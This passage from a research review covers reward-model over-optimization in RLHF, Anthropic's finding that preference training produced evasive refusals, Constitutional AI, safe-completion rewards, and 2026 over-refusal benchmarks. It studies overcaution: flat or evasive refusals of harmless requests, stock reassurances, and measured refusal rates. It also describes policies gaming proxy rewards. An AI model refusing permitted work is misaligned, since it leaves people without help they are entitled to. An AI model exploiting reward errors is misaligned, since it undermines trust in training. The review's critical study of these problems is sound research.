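Substituting this back gives a peak gain of β × d, where d is its value at the peak. The gain returns to zero at d = e^(α/β), which is e times as far as the peak in d and about 7.4 times as far in KL divergence. Beyond that, the policy is worse than the initial policy.

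The table shows this calculation for two illustrative reward models, both with α = 0.6, the first with β = 0.3 and the second with β = 0.2. The values show the shape of the curve and are not Gao and colleagues' measurements.

| KL divergence (nats) | d | True gain, β = 0.3 | True gain, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| 7.4 | 2.7 | 0.82 (peak) | 1.09 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.74 | 1.29 |
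| 36 | 6 | 0.37 | 1.45 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 0.00 | 1.48 (peak) |
| 100 | 10 | −0.91 | 1.39 |

At 55 nats, the first policy has lost all its gains, while the second is at its peak. Cutting β by a third raised the maximum gain by about 80 percent and moved the peak to more than seven times as many nats.

The formula is hard to use for deciding when to stop because the predicted peak is sensitive to α/β. A developer could measure true quality at a few early snapshots, fit α and β, and extrapolate. But if the true ratio is 2 and the estimate is 2.5, the predicted peak is at 20 nats instead of 7.4. In a real project, people would judge true quality, so the estimate would also be noisy.

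### What moved the peak

Gao and colleagues varied the size of the reward model while holding the policy and the amount of data fixed. For PPO, α was nearly the same at every size, while β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its parameter count. True quality therefore peaked higher and later with larger reward models. In the table, using a larger reward model corresponds to moving from the third column toward the fourth.

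More comparisons also raised the gold score and weakened over-optimization, but the pattern was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and repeating the same data barely helped. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693. Averaged over model sizes, one pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

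The size of the policy mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training. Both reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence, although one might expect a more capable policy to find the proxy's errors sooner. The gap between the proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. They compared only two sizes, so this is weak evidence about much larger policies.

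Independent normal noise, as in the earlier tables, can explain why true quality falls short of the proxy's score, but not why it declines. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers might always be better within that data, so the proxy learns to reward length, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after this stops helping. They report seeing very long answers in other experiments with the same models, even where a short answer would have been better. On their reading, noise explains most of the difference between α and the slope of the proxy's score, and unfamiliar answers explain most of β. They based this interpretation on the fitted curves and did not test it separately.

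### The penalty on policy change

Developers use the KL penalty partly in the hope of limiting over-optimization. Gao and colleagues trained policies without a penalty and with penalties of different strengths, and found that the policies had the same gold scores at the same KL divergence. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a lower KL divergence, so it worked like stopping training early.

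The penalty raised the proxy's score at a given divergence but not the gold model's, so a developer watching only the proxy would have seen a misleading improvement. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, Bai and colleagues lost little by setting their penalty so low that it barely affected training.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced the experiment's main pattern with openly available models. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold model trained on human preferences, proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. With one proxy as the reward and a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong, a penalty coefficient of 0.2 prevented the fall in true reward, but the policy ended up considerably worse than it could have been,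 as it would if training had stopped too early.

Training five proxies and giving the policy the lowest of their five scores, or their average minus an amount that grows with their disagreement, gave better results. Either method, combined with a KL penalty of only 0.01, stopped true quality from falling, with no noticeable loss in performance. The five proxies started from the same pretrained model and saw the same data, so combining their scores helps mainly with errors that differ between them. Eisenstein and colleagues found errors that all their reward models shared, and taking the lowest score does not correct those.

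### Agreement with the Anthropic study

The simulations support two of Anthropic's findings. First, the proxy's score eventually grew roughly linearly with √KL, as in Anthropic's runs and as the theory allows. However, Gao and colleagues saw an early bend and found no formula that predicted the score well. Second, larger reward models were harder to exploit. In Anthropic's study, the shared origin of the largest train and test PMs might have caused this result, but it could not have done so in the simulations.

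Gao and colleagues found a fall in true reward that Anthropic's study had not shown. Anthropic's split-data runs showed only a gap between two scores, and its crowdworkers still preferred the later snapshots to the initial policy. These results fit Gao and colleagues' curve if Anthropic stopped training before the peak or not far beyond it. That is plausible, because true reward peaks later with larger reward models and Anthropic's PMs had up to 52 billion parameters. But Gao and colleagues' largest proxy had 3 billion parameters, so their curves don't show where the peak would be for a 52-billion-parameter PM, and neither do Anthropic's data.

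In a human evaluation reported in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), ordinary PPO improved the policy after 79 training steps but made it much worse by step 158, while the proxy's score rose throughout. Two snapshots are too few to trace a curve, but they show that the decline is not an artifact of using a model as the judge. The earlier work on summaries had also found this decline with human raters.

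### The same shape without a reward model

Some newer methods skip the reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the best known, trains the policy on the comparisons themselves by raising the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether over-optimization still occurs without a reward model. They used DPO and two similar methods to train models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to a reference summary.

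Quality rose and then fell as KL divergence increased in all three methods. Policies that were allowed to move further often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted these results well, though a quadratic in d fitted about equally well. Rafailov and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained a 2-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's own helpful and harmless comparisons. They argue that a limited set of comparisons is compatible with many policies, some of which give high probability to answers that appear nowhere in the data. Training without a reward model therefore removes one source of errors on unfamiliar answers, but such errors can still occur.

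### How far a given amount of data can take a policy

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how α and β change with the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues looked for one in September 2026. In their theory, the ceiling on true quality grows roughly as √(min(log M, K)), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence.

The researchers tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward. It judged answers that a 4-billion-parameter chat model had written to 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena users. Each prompt had 600 answers, paired into 300 comparisons, for up to 300,000 comparisons in all. The researchers trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on subsets of this data, the smallest containing 600 comparisons. For each proxy, they then drew up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, kept the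 answer the proxy scored highest from progressively larger samples, and recorded the highest gold reward reached.

With the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) accounted for 99.2 percent of the variation in that peak reward, compared with 80 percent for a curve based on √M and 57 percent for one based on M. This is strong evidence that gains from more data flatten out quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact law. A curve based on log M accounted for 99.0 percent, and it has nearly the same shape as the √(log M) curve between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter proxies, statistical tests on consistent labels did favor √(log M) over log M.

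Aouad and colleagues fitted the height and steepness of each curve to the data, so they tested only how the gain grows with M, not the constants in their theory. They also enlarged their datasets by adding prompts, from two to 1,000, with 300 comparisons for each. Some of the apparent effect of more comparisons may therefore come from more varied prompts. A typical conversation in Anthropic's data yielded about four comparisons, so the data were much more varied for their size, and Anthropic's PMs might have learned more from each comparison.

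As a practical rule, the distance a policy moves should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Slower growth leaves some of the information in the data unused, while with faster growth the extra movement mostly exploits the proxy's errors. The ceiling stops rising at log(1 + 2pM) nats, where p is the share of answers relevant to a prompt and represents how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to others.

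If a developer has 10,000 comparisons and p is one in ten, the limit is log(2,001), or 7.6 nats. With best-of-n sampling, the policy reaches that limit at about 5,400 draws. If σ, the spread of true quality among answers, is 1, the gain at that distance is at most √(2 × 7.6), or 3.9 points. The table extends the example to other amounts of data.

| Comparisons | Useful distance (nats) | Best-of-n draws | Bound on true gain (σ = 1) |
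|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.3 | 550 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 7.6 | 5,400 | 3.9 |
| 100,000 | 9.9 | 54,000 | 4.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.2 | 540,000 | 4.9 |

Each tenfold increase in comparison data justifies going about 2.3 nats further. A developer who pays for ten times as many comparisons but stops at the old distance gets no increase in the bound.

These distances are rough, because nobody knows p for a real dataset and Aouad and colleagues' proof leaves a wide margin. They show that some policy can always reach a gain of the same general form, but with log(p√(2M)) in place of the larger limit. For 10,000 comparisons and a p of one in ten, that is 2.6 nats instead of 7.6. The rule is more useful for deciding how much further to train after collecting more data than for setting the first stopping point.

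The bound also stays flat beyond the limit, whereas Gao and colleagues measured a fall in true quality. The 2026 law describes the most a developer could get out of the data, and one who trains past the limit may end up with much less.

### What a gold model leaves out

In these experiments, the same model supplies the labels and defines true quality, so a proxy that predicted the labels perfectly would be a perfect reward. This is not true of a preference model trained on people's choices. The simulations therefore cover two of the four sources of mismatch, too little data and unfamiliar answers, and exclude shared biases and unnoticed errors by design. If people have blind spots that a policy can learn to exploit, true quality may start falling earlier than the simulated curves suggest, and human ratings would not show the fall.

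A gold model also scores some answers oddly, and the experiment treats those scores as correct. Gao and colleagues give sample answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, the proxy picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. From 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked one about a pothole that lets in water and damages passing vehicles. That answer's gold score was 0.55, so the experiment counts it as better than the correct answer, the sponge. One riddle hardly affects an average over many prompts, but it shows that "true reward" here means agreement with a 6-billion-parameter model.

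Gold and proxy models may also make the same mistakes. When they do, the shared errors count as quality, and the experiment understates over-optimization. Gao and colleagues built both from GPT-3 models, and they list the correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not carry over to human raters. Aouad and colleagues reduced this risk by basing the gold model on Meta's Llama and the proxies on Alibaba's Qwen.

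Real raters are also inconsistent, unlike Gao and colleagues' gold model. They tried drawing labels at random according to the model's confidence, but went back to fixed labels because the random ones gave noisier results. Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of their labels because, they report, human raters typically agree with each other in 60 to 75 percent of comparisons. Two raters who each depart from a common standard a quarter of the time would agree 62.5 percent of the time, close to the 63 percent agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers.

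The inconsistency changes what a simulation finds. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced human raters with GPT-4. Although GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other (65 versus 66 percent), reward models trained on its consistent choices did not reproduce the over-optimization that appeared with human data. That appeared only when they used 13 different simulated raters and flipped a quarter of the labels at random. Gao and colleagues did see true quality fall with perfectly consistent labels, perhaps because most of their proxies were far smaller than the gold model and could not have matched it even with clean labels.

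Label noise also lowers the true quality that training can reach, without changing the general pattern. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* reports that flipping 15 percent of the labels reduced the gold reward of every training method it compared. Aouad and colleagues drew labels at random in proportion to the gold model's confidence, which changed about a third of them. Their law still accounted for about 95 percent of the variation, although log M now fitted slightly better than the square root of log M for the smallest proxy.

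Random flips are a crude imitation of human error because they are as likely in clear-cut comparisons as in close ones, whereas people mostly disagree about close calls. Aouad and colleagues' method is more realistic in this respect, because it reverses close calls most often. But both kinds of noise average out as data accumulate, unlike a bias that most raters share.

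## Observed behavior: evasive answers to sensitive questions

At an earlier stage of the project, Bai and colleagues found that many of their RLHF policies gave the same exaggerated replies to all remotely sensitive questions. For example, they recommended therapy and professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. This habit came from Anthropic's instructions to raters for the red-team sessions, and it made the models much less useful.

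The final model still gave some evasive answers when Bai and colleagues tested it on PALMS, a set of sensitive questions from another research project. Asked who the most beautiful person is, the model apologized, claimed to have no criteria for deciding, and added "I'm just an AI assistant with no opinion on subjective matters like beauty." The question is harmless, and a better reply might have explained how ideas of beauty differ. Bai and colleagues chose the question to illustrate avoidance. For each prompt, they generated 17 replies and printed the one with the median preference model score, so this reply was typical by that measure.

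The same model handled other questions better. Asked whether two men should be allowed to marry, it said it had no opinion, then described American law and public opinion and concluded that they should. Asked whether people with mental illness are crazy, it disagreed and explained why.

### How the labels taught the assistant to refuse

Red-team raters picked the more harmful reply and the chat continued from it, so red-team conversations got worse as they went on, while helpfulness conversations tended to improve. Anthropic wanted raters to be able to fully trick and exploit the models, which suited its other research on harmful behavior.

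If a rater asks how to get into a neighbor's wifi, one reply might recommend a hacking app while the other is "I can't answer that." The rater picks the app as the more harmful reply, and the preference model correctly learns that the refusal was better. But the conversation then continues from the hacking advice, so the data never include one in which the assistant declined, the rater pushed back, and the assistant handled it well. Bai and colleagues write that beyond the first turn, their models never learned what a sophisticated response to a harmful request might be like.

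The preference model may not have learned to favor refusals with explanations even from comparisons at the first turn of a conversation. If one reply refuses flatly and the other explains why breaking into someone's network is wrong, a rater looking for the more harmful reply will often pick the explanation, because a flat refusal contains nothing to object to. The preference model then learns to prefer the flat refusal.

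Refusing also takes little skill, since the policy only has to recognize a harmful request. Another experiment by Bai and colleagues suggests that this is easy. They detected red-team prompts by measuring how far each prompt's internal representation in a language model lay from those of ordinary helpfulness prompts. With no harmful examples to learn from, the best 52-billion-parameter detector scored a random red-team prompt as more unusual than a random helpfulness prompt about 85 percent of the time. With 10 harmful examples, the figure was 94 percent, and even the 13-million-parameter model reached 86 percent.

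These detectors separated two quite different sets of prompts. A user complaining about a bad day is a harder case, because people say similar things in both kinds of session. A simple calculation shows how refusals could spread to such remarks. Suppose that refusing beats answering by 3 points when a request is harmful, and answering beats refusing by 1 point when it isn't. If the policy treats a whole type of request alike, and a fraction q of such requests are harmful, then refusing all of them changes the average reward by:

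3q − (1 − q) = 4q − 1

The policy gets more reward by deflecting every complaint whenever more than a quarter of complaints come from red-team sessions. If 30 of every 100 do, this means deflecting all 100, including the 70 from users who wanted an ordinary reply.

Bai and colleagues partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts during RLHF. In the example, doubling the ordinary complaints to 140 lowers the harmful share to 30 in 170, or 18 percent, and answering becomes the better strategy. The policy then deflects ordinary remarks less often, but it doesn't learn a better reply to harmful requests, because the preference model's scores for those replies stay the same.

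### Scores at the edge of the data

Bai and colleagues diagnosed the problem from the preference model's scores. As they trained a 52-billion-parameter policy, they periodically had it answer held-out helpfulness and red-team prompts, and compared the model's scores for those answers with its scores for the answers in the comparison data. The policy's average score stayed well within the range of the data on helpfulness prompts, but on red-team prompts it reached the upper tail, where the preference model had few examples to learn from. They concluded that the policy was over-optimized for harmlessness and probably under-optimized for helpfulness, and they expected such an assistant to be very hard to red-team but not very helpful.

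A score at the edge of the data is a warning sign, but it doesn't show that the replies are bad, because a policy that responded very well to harmful requests would also score there. Bai and colleagues knew the replies were bad from reading them.

Bai and colleagues explain why collecting more high-scoring examples, the usual remedy when they are scarce, would have failed here. If a flat refusal is the least harmful reply, more comparisons will only confirm that it ranks highest. They wanted the assistant to act as what they informally call a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request is harmful and perhaps trying to talk the person out of it. Training for this would require raters to pick out the best reply, but Anthropic's red-team raters had never been looking for it. Their data therefore taught the models what to avoid and gave almost no guidance on what to do. The online data added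 no red-team comparisons.

A preference model that predicted the red-team raters' choices perfectly would still have rewarded evasive answers. The error came from the question Anthropic asked the raters, so neither a larger preference model nor more answers to the same question could have corrected it.

Bai and colleagues recommend that other developers have raters choose the better reply instead. An early version of the experiment asked for the least harmful reply, but raters sometimes found it confusing to provoke harmful behavior while rewarding its absence, and often made errors. New data collection would therefore need clearer instructions as well as a different question.

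### Mixing helpful and harmless data

Bai and colleagues also measured how strongly the helpfulness and red-team data conflict. They trained preference models (PMs) on mixtures that ranged from all helpfulness comparisons to all red-team comparisons in steps of 10 percentage points. Every mixture contained 42,000 comparisons, so the amount of data couldn't explain differences between the models.

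Preference models (PMs) trained only on helpfulness data or only on red-team data did much worse than chance on the other kind. To score below chance, a PM must have learned a preference that is reversed on the new data. A PM trained on helpfulness probably gives a high score to any reply that does what the user asked, which in a red-team session is often the harmful reply. A PM trained only on red-team data learns to prefer replies that withhold help.

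Bai and colleagues read this as evidence that helpfulness and harmlessness are anti-correlated objectives. Part of the conflict is surely real, since an assistant can't help with a bank robbery and also be harmless. But the red-team labels may have exaggerated it. If raters' choices taught the preference model to favor flat refusals over thoughtful ones, some of the measured conflict is between helpfulness and evasion. The mixing experiment can't separate this from the real conflict, because it tested every preference model on comparisons labeled the same way. In their discussion, Bai and colleagues do attribute part of the tension to how they collected the data.

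The largest PMs coped best with mixed data. Their average accuracy on the two kinds of comparison changed little across most mixtures and dropped steeply only near the extremes, while the small PMs had a distinct peak in the middle. A second experiment kept all the data and changed the weight of the red-team comparisons:

total loss = helpfulness loss + λ × harmlessness loss

| Effect of raising λ from 1 to 10 | Change in accuracy on helpfulness comparisons |
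|---|---|
| 13-million-parameter PM | −7.4 points |
| 52-billion-parameter PM | −1.5 points |

Average accuracy on the two test sets was higher with λ at 2 or 3 than at 1. This may only reflect the makeup of the static dataset, which had about 2.2 times as many helpfulness comparisons as red-team ones, so a λ of 2.2 would give the two kinds of comparison equal total weight.

Bai and colleagues suggest that a PM may first identify the kind of conversation it is scoring and then apply the matching standard. Larger models would do this more accurately, so a heavy weight on harmlessness would do less damage to their scoring of ordinary requests. In the earlier calculation, a larger policy could distinguish a complaint about a bad day from a real provocation and treat them differently. Fewer ordinary users would then get a deflection. The standard for harmful requests would not change, so a flat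 refusal would still score highest on them.

### What one observed habit can establish

Bai and colleagues describe exaggerated replies from models at an early stage of the project. They don't say how often these replies occurred or give a comparison group. Their account shows that training against this reward can produce a policy with a serious fault, but not how common the fault was or how much worse it was than in the initial policy.

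The study can't prove what caused the evasive answers. The explanation based on the red-team labels fits the facts, and the score distributions support it, but Bai and colleagues worked it out afterward. The initial policy had learned to imitate a polite and cautious prompt, so it might already have leaned towards stock replies that RLHF then amplified. A direct test would pair a flat refusal with an explained refusal for each of a set of harmful requests, then compare the preference model's scores with the raters' choices. If the raters preferred the explained refusals and the preference model scored the flat ones higher, the cause would lie in the preference model. If both favored the flat refusals, the cause would lie with the raters or their instructions.

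The case report identified evasive replies, a fault that Anthropic's measurements would have missed. Held-out comparisons, a test preference model and crowdworkers' choices between snapshots all depend on raters' answers to the same question, so none of them would have penalized an evasive reply. Someone had to read the replies with a broader idea of what a good assistant does to notice the fault.

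### Constitutional AI

Anthropic published its next paper on the subject, *Constitutional AI*, in December 2022. In it, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) confirm the diagnosis and add that, after an objectionable request, the old assistant could get stuck giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. They attribute this to crowdworkers rewarding evasive responses to harmful requests. In the main text they say they asked workers to choose the more harmless reply, whereas the April paper describes asking for the more harmful one. They add in a footnote that the April instruction may also have contributed. The discrepancy matters little because either question favors a flat refusal.

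The new method replaced human labels for harmlessness with a model's judgments based on 16 written principles. In the first of its two stages, a helpful model answered a harmful request, criticized its answer according to one of the principles, and rewrote it. In the wifi example, the model first recommended an app, then revised its reply to call hacking an invasion of the neighbor's privacy, advise strongly against it and warn of legal trouble. The researchers then trained a model to imitate the revisions.

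In the second stage, this model wrote pairs of replies to harmful requests, and another language model chose the better reply in each pair according to a principle. Anthropic trained a preference model on about 183,000 of these choices and about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness, then ran RLHF as before. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues report that the resulting model was "virtually never evasive" and often gave nuanced replies to hostile prompts.

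To test the models, the researchers had crowdworkers make about 18,400 comparisons between 24 snapshots from different training runs. They changed the instructions for these tests, telling workers to prefer the more thoughtful and transparent reply when two were equally harmless. Under the new instructions, the harmlessness Elo score of the policy trained on human harmlessness labels fell in the later stages of training. Yet a separate model, trained to predict people's ratings of how harmful whole conversations were, scored the same policy as progressively less harmful. The researchers suspect that the policy was becoming increasingly evasive, which the new instructions penalized.

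This result is better evidence about the reward than the original case report. Anthropic had trained that policy's preference model on comparisons from the earlier period, and changing the question put to raters turned a rising score into a falling one. The comparison is confounded, however, because the test workers also came from a different company, Surge AI, and the underlying language models had improved. The success of the new method also doesn't prove that the old labels caused the evasion, since the method changed both the source of the labels and the policy's starting point.

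Training against the new reward for too long also produced exaggerated replies. Some over-trained models responded too harshly to harmful prompts. Others added the same soothing phrases to most of their replies, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model firmly rejected the idea, then assured the questioner that they were valued and worthy exactly as they were. These reassurances closely resemble the earlier advice about therapy.

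Bai, Kadavath and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage over-reactive replies, which seemed to help. Using many principles instead of one also made the preference model more robust.

Another remedy limited how confident the labels could be. When the judging model reasoned step by step before choosing, its stated preference was nearly always close to 0 or 100 percent. Anthropic restricted these values to between 40 and 60 percent and found that the trained models gave less extreme replies. Under the PM formula, a 99 percent preference corresponds to a gap of 4.6 points between the two replies' scores, while a 60 percent preference corresponds to a gap of only about 0.4. The smaller gap probably explains the result, because the policy's reward then rises much less when it pushes any one feature of its replies to an extreme.

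### Grading the content of the answer

OpenAI changed the reward itself. In ordinary refusal training, a model learns to judge whether a request is acceptable, then comply or refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how much such a model's response can depend on wording. They asked OpenAI's o3 model for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic compound in two ways. It fully answered the version that read like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one outright.

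Their alternative, used in GPT-5, scores the reply. One reward model rates its safety from 0 to 1 according to a written policy, and another rates its helpfulness from 0 to 1. The reward is the product of the two:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear reason for declining or a safer alternative. The table gives illustrative scores for three replies to a dangerous request.

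| Reply | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with reasons and a safe alternative | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Anthropic's 2022 labels ranked flat refusals of harmful requests at or near the top. Under the reward used here, a flat refusal scores only slightly higher than a dangerous answer, and a reply much like the hostage negotiator's scores highest. On a harmless request, a full answer scores 1 and a flat refusal scores 0.1, so the reward also discourages needless refusals.

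Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts drawn from ChatGPT traffic. The new training made answers safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, while safety stayed about the same on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. On malicious requests, the helpfulness of the safe answers rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. A flat refusal gets the lowest mark on that scale by definition, so a model trained to avoid flat refusals was bound to score higher. The gain on benign requests was small, so most of the improvement came from better ways of declining.

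Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, provided a more independent check. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, they rated 90 percent of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87 percent of the refusal-trained model's. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53 percent of pairs, the other model's in 30 percent, and the two tied in the rest. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3, but those two models differ in many other ways.

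The controlled model did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, although Yuan and colleagues argue that its extra failures were probably less severe. The new reward is still a learned estimate, so a policy could learn to attach a list of stock alternatives to every refusal, as Anthropic's over-trained models attached reassurance. If the helpfulness model scored such lists highly, the reward would not discourage them.

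Other developers have moved in the same direction. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on training models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals.

### Over-refusal in 2026

Researchers now use the term over-refusal for the general problem of a model declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of "How to kill a python process", a routine programming question. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces the problem to features of harmful training requests that a model comes to associate with refusing. Models were more likely to refuse harmless requests that were closer in meaning to those triggers. Adding harmless training examples that resembled the triggers, a more targeted version of Anthropic's partial fix, reduced the problem substantially. However, according to *Revisiting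 Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), existing methods still reveal little about why models trained on correct safety labels reject harmless requests.

Refusal rates vary widely between models. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 openly available models, most of them small or a few years old. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that look suspicious, refusal rates ranged from 0.26 percent for a small DeepSeek model to 40.7 percent for Airavata, an Indian model. Llama-3-8B refused 11 percent. It declined to give guidance on creating a website for debatable content with a focus on free speech, and offered to help with something else. It also refused to answer a user who wrote about being proud to be Jewish, saying a reply might seem discriminatory.

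Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones. The small DeepSeek model complied with 30 percent of the harmful requests, and Airavata complied with 12 percent despite its many refusals. Qwen-2.5-7B was below 1 percent on both measures. Safety therefore doesn't require over-refusal, though a developer who adjusts a single model may still face a trade-off. Refusal behavior also seemed more consistent within a family of models than between families, which Al Hasan and Biswas attribute to training objectives. With so few generations per family, the difference wasn't statistically significant.

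Newer commercial models vary just as widely on specialized work. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 141 protein-design requests in matched sets of three. Within each set, only the target protein changed, from a harmless human protein to one from a dangerous organism or toxin. The models' overall refusal rates ranged from under 1 percent to about 95 percent. On the public leaderboard run by Applied Scientific Intelligence, the company behind the benchmark, Grok 4.20 refused 3 percent of the harmless requests and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4 percent, while Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each refused 33 percent.

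Claude Opus 4.7 was worse than earlier versions at separating dangerous requests from harmless ones. Weidener and colleagues measured this by subtracting each model's refusal rate on the harmless set from its refusal rate on the dangerous set. The difference was 65 percent smaller for Opus 4.7, with no improvement on the dangerous set. Since Opus 4.5 and 4.6 already refused all the dangerous requests, Opus 4.7 must have refused roughly three quarters of the harmless ones.

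These refusals are probably weak evidence about a reward model. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals carried the same reason code, and its refusals of a separate set of plainly harmful requests were returned as content filter blocks. Weidener and colleagues therefore treat the effect as a property of Anthropic's service, not necessarily of the models behind it.

Refusal rates depend as much on the test as on the model. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on LessWrong, reports that Opus 4.5 refused 0.23 percent of benign requests in Anthropic's own evaluation, up from 0.05 percent for Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.5 refused 33 percent on RefusalBench. Anthropic's evaluation covers many sensitive topics, while RefusalBench covers only one, where a filter may be especially strict.

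Later models show no steady trend in over-refusal. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cybersecurity coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. In July, Anthropic said Claude Opus 5 had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Anthropic deliberately set the cybersecurity filters for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, to block some harmless requests while it works on making the filters more accurate.

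## Trials of the remedy: collecting new feedback on the newest model

Bai and colleagues attributed the weakness of their preference models (PMs) at high scores to a lack of comparisons between very good answers. To fill this gap, Anthropic had raters compare answers written by its newest policies, then retrained on the results. Bai and colleagues call this iterated online RLHF.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an earlier use of this idea, in training runs of 2 million PPO episodes during which people kept labeling the policy's latest output. The researchers retrained the reward model 19 times after its initial training, each time on all the labels so far, and paused the policy's training whenever labeling fell behind schedule. Three quarters of the additional labels were due by the halfway point of the run. Fresh labels were important for summarization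 but not for simpler changes of style, perhaps because a policy has to move further from its starting point to summarize well.

### The weekly loop

In each round, Anthropic trained the best policy it could against the current preference model, and raters chatted with that policy and compared its answers as usual. Anthropic then combined the new comparisons with all the old ones, trained new preference models on them, and trained new policies against those models. It started both models afresh each time, whereas "online" training usually means that one model keeps learning as data arrive. Anthropic repeated this process about once a week for five weeks and collected 22,000 comparisons.

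Raters who see answers that the current PM overrates can mark them down, and the next PM can learn from the correction.

However, the correction works only if the answers raters compare differ in meaningful ways, and RLHF tends to reduce a policy's entropy, a measure of how widely its probability is spread over different answers. If training has taught a policy to open every answer with "Great question", both answers in each pair contain the phrase, so the raters' choices give no information about whether it deserves a higher score. In a more extreme case, if a policy gives one favorite answer 95 percent of the time, raters would see two identical answers in about 90 percent of pairs.

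Bai and colleagues partly dealt with this by deploying several models at once, including snapshots from different points in training and from different rounds. Raters could then compare a reply that used the phrase with one from an older snapshot that didn't. Their choices also counted towards the models' Elo scores, which Anthropic used to track its progress.

### Better answers, according to the preference model

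Bai and colleagues first checked whether the data had improved by using their final preference model, trained on all the comparisons, to score held-out helpfulness answers from the original assistant, from rejection sampling and from the online policies. The average score rose in that order. The original data had few answers with very high scores, while the rejection-sampling and online data had far more.

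This shows that the loop produced the kind of data it was meant to, but it is weak evidence that the answers were better. The online policies had trained against earlier preference models built from many of the same comparisons as the final one, so the final model would probably have given their answers high scores even for habits it wrongly favored. Raters also compare only answers to the same request, so their choices don't directly determine how answers from different conversations should score against each other, as comparing the three distributions requires.

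The final PM predicted raters' choices in 74 percent of held-out comparisons from the original assistant, 70 percent from rejection sampling and 67 percent from the online policies. Bai and colleagues took the decline as a sign that better answers are harder to tell apart, which made them optimistic that online training would outperform rejection sampling in the long run. The decline is ambiguous in the same way as the earlier test on high-scoring pairs. If Anthropic withheld its usual 5 percent of the online data, the online test set had only about 1,100 comparisons, and sampling error alone could move the 67 percent by nearly three points either way.

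All three figures are for the same PM, so we can't tell from them whether the new data made PMs more accurate on good answers. To find out, one would take a PM trained without the online data, test it on the online comparisons, and see how far its accuracy fell below 67 percent.

### A test with equal amounts of data

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the online policies to those trained on the static dataset. Bai and colleagues note that the comparison was unfair because online training used about 20 percent more data and better settings. The online preference model could process conversations of up to 2,048 tokens instead of 1,024. PPO also used each sample four times instead of once, which typically made training more stable.

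The extra data probably mattered least. The online comparisons increased the helpfulness data by 23 percent, and Anthropic's formula for PM accuracy predicts that this would add only about 0.3 percentage points. But the formula treats all comparisons as equally informative, and the loop was meant to collect more informative ones.

Bai and colleagues ran a controlled experiment to separate the effects of data quality and data quantity. It used two 52-billion-parameter policies, both trained only for helpfulness and with identical settings.

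| | Base run | Mixed run |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons from the original assistant | 44,000 | about 15,000 |
| Comparisons from rejection sampling | 0 | about 15,000 |
| Comparisons from online policies | 0 | about 15,000 |

Each policy was trained against its own preference model. Crowdworkers then compared snapshots from the two runs and clearly preferred the policy from the run with mixed data. Bai and colleagues conclude that online training works, and that its gains don't come merely from a larger dataset or better settings.

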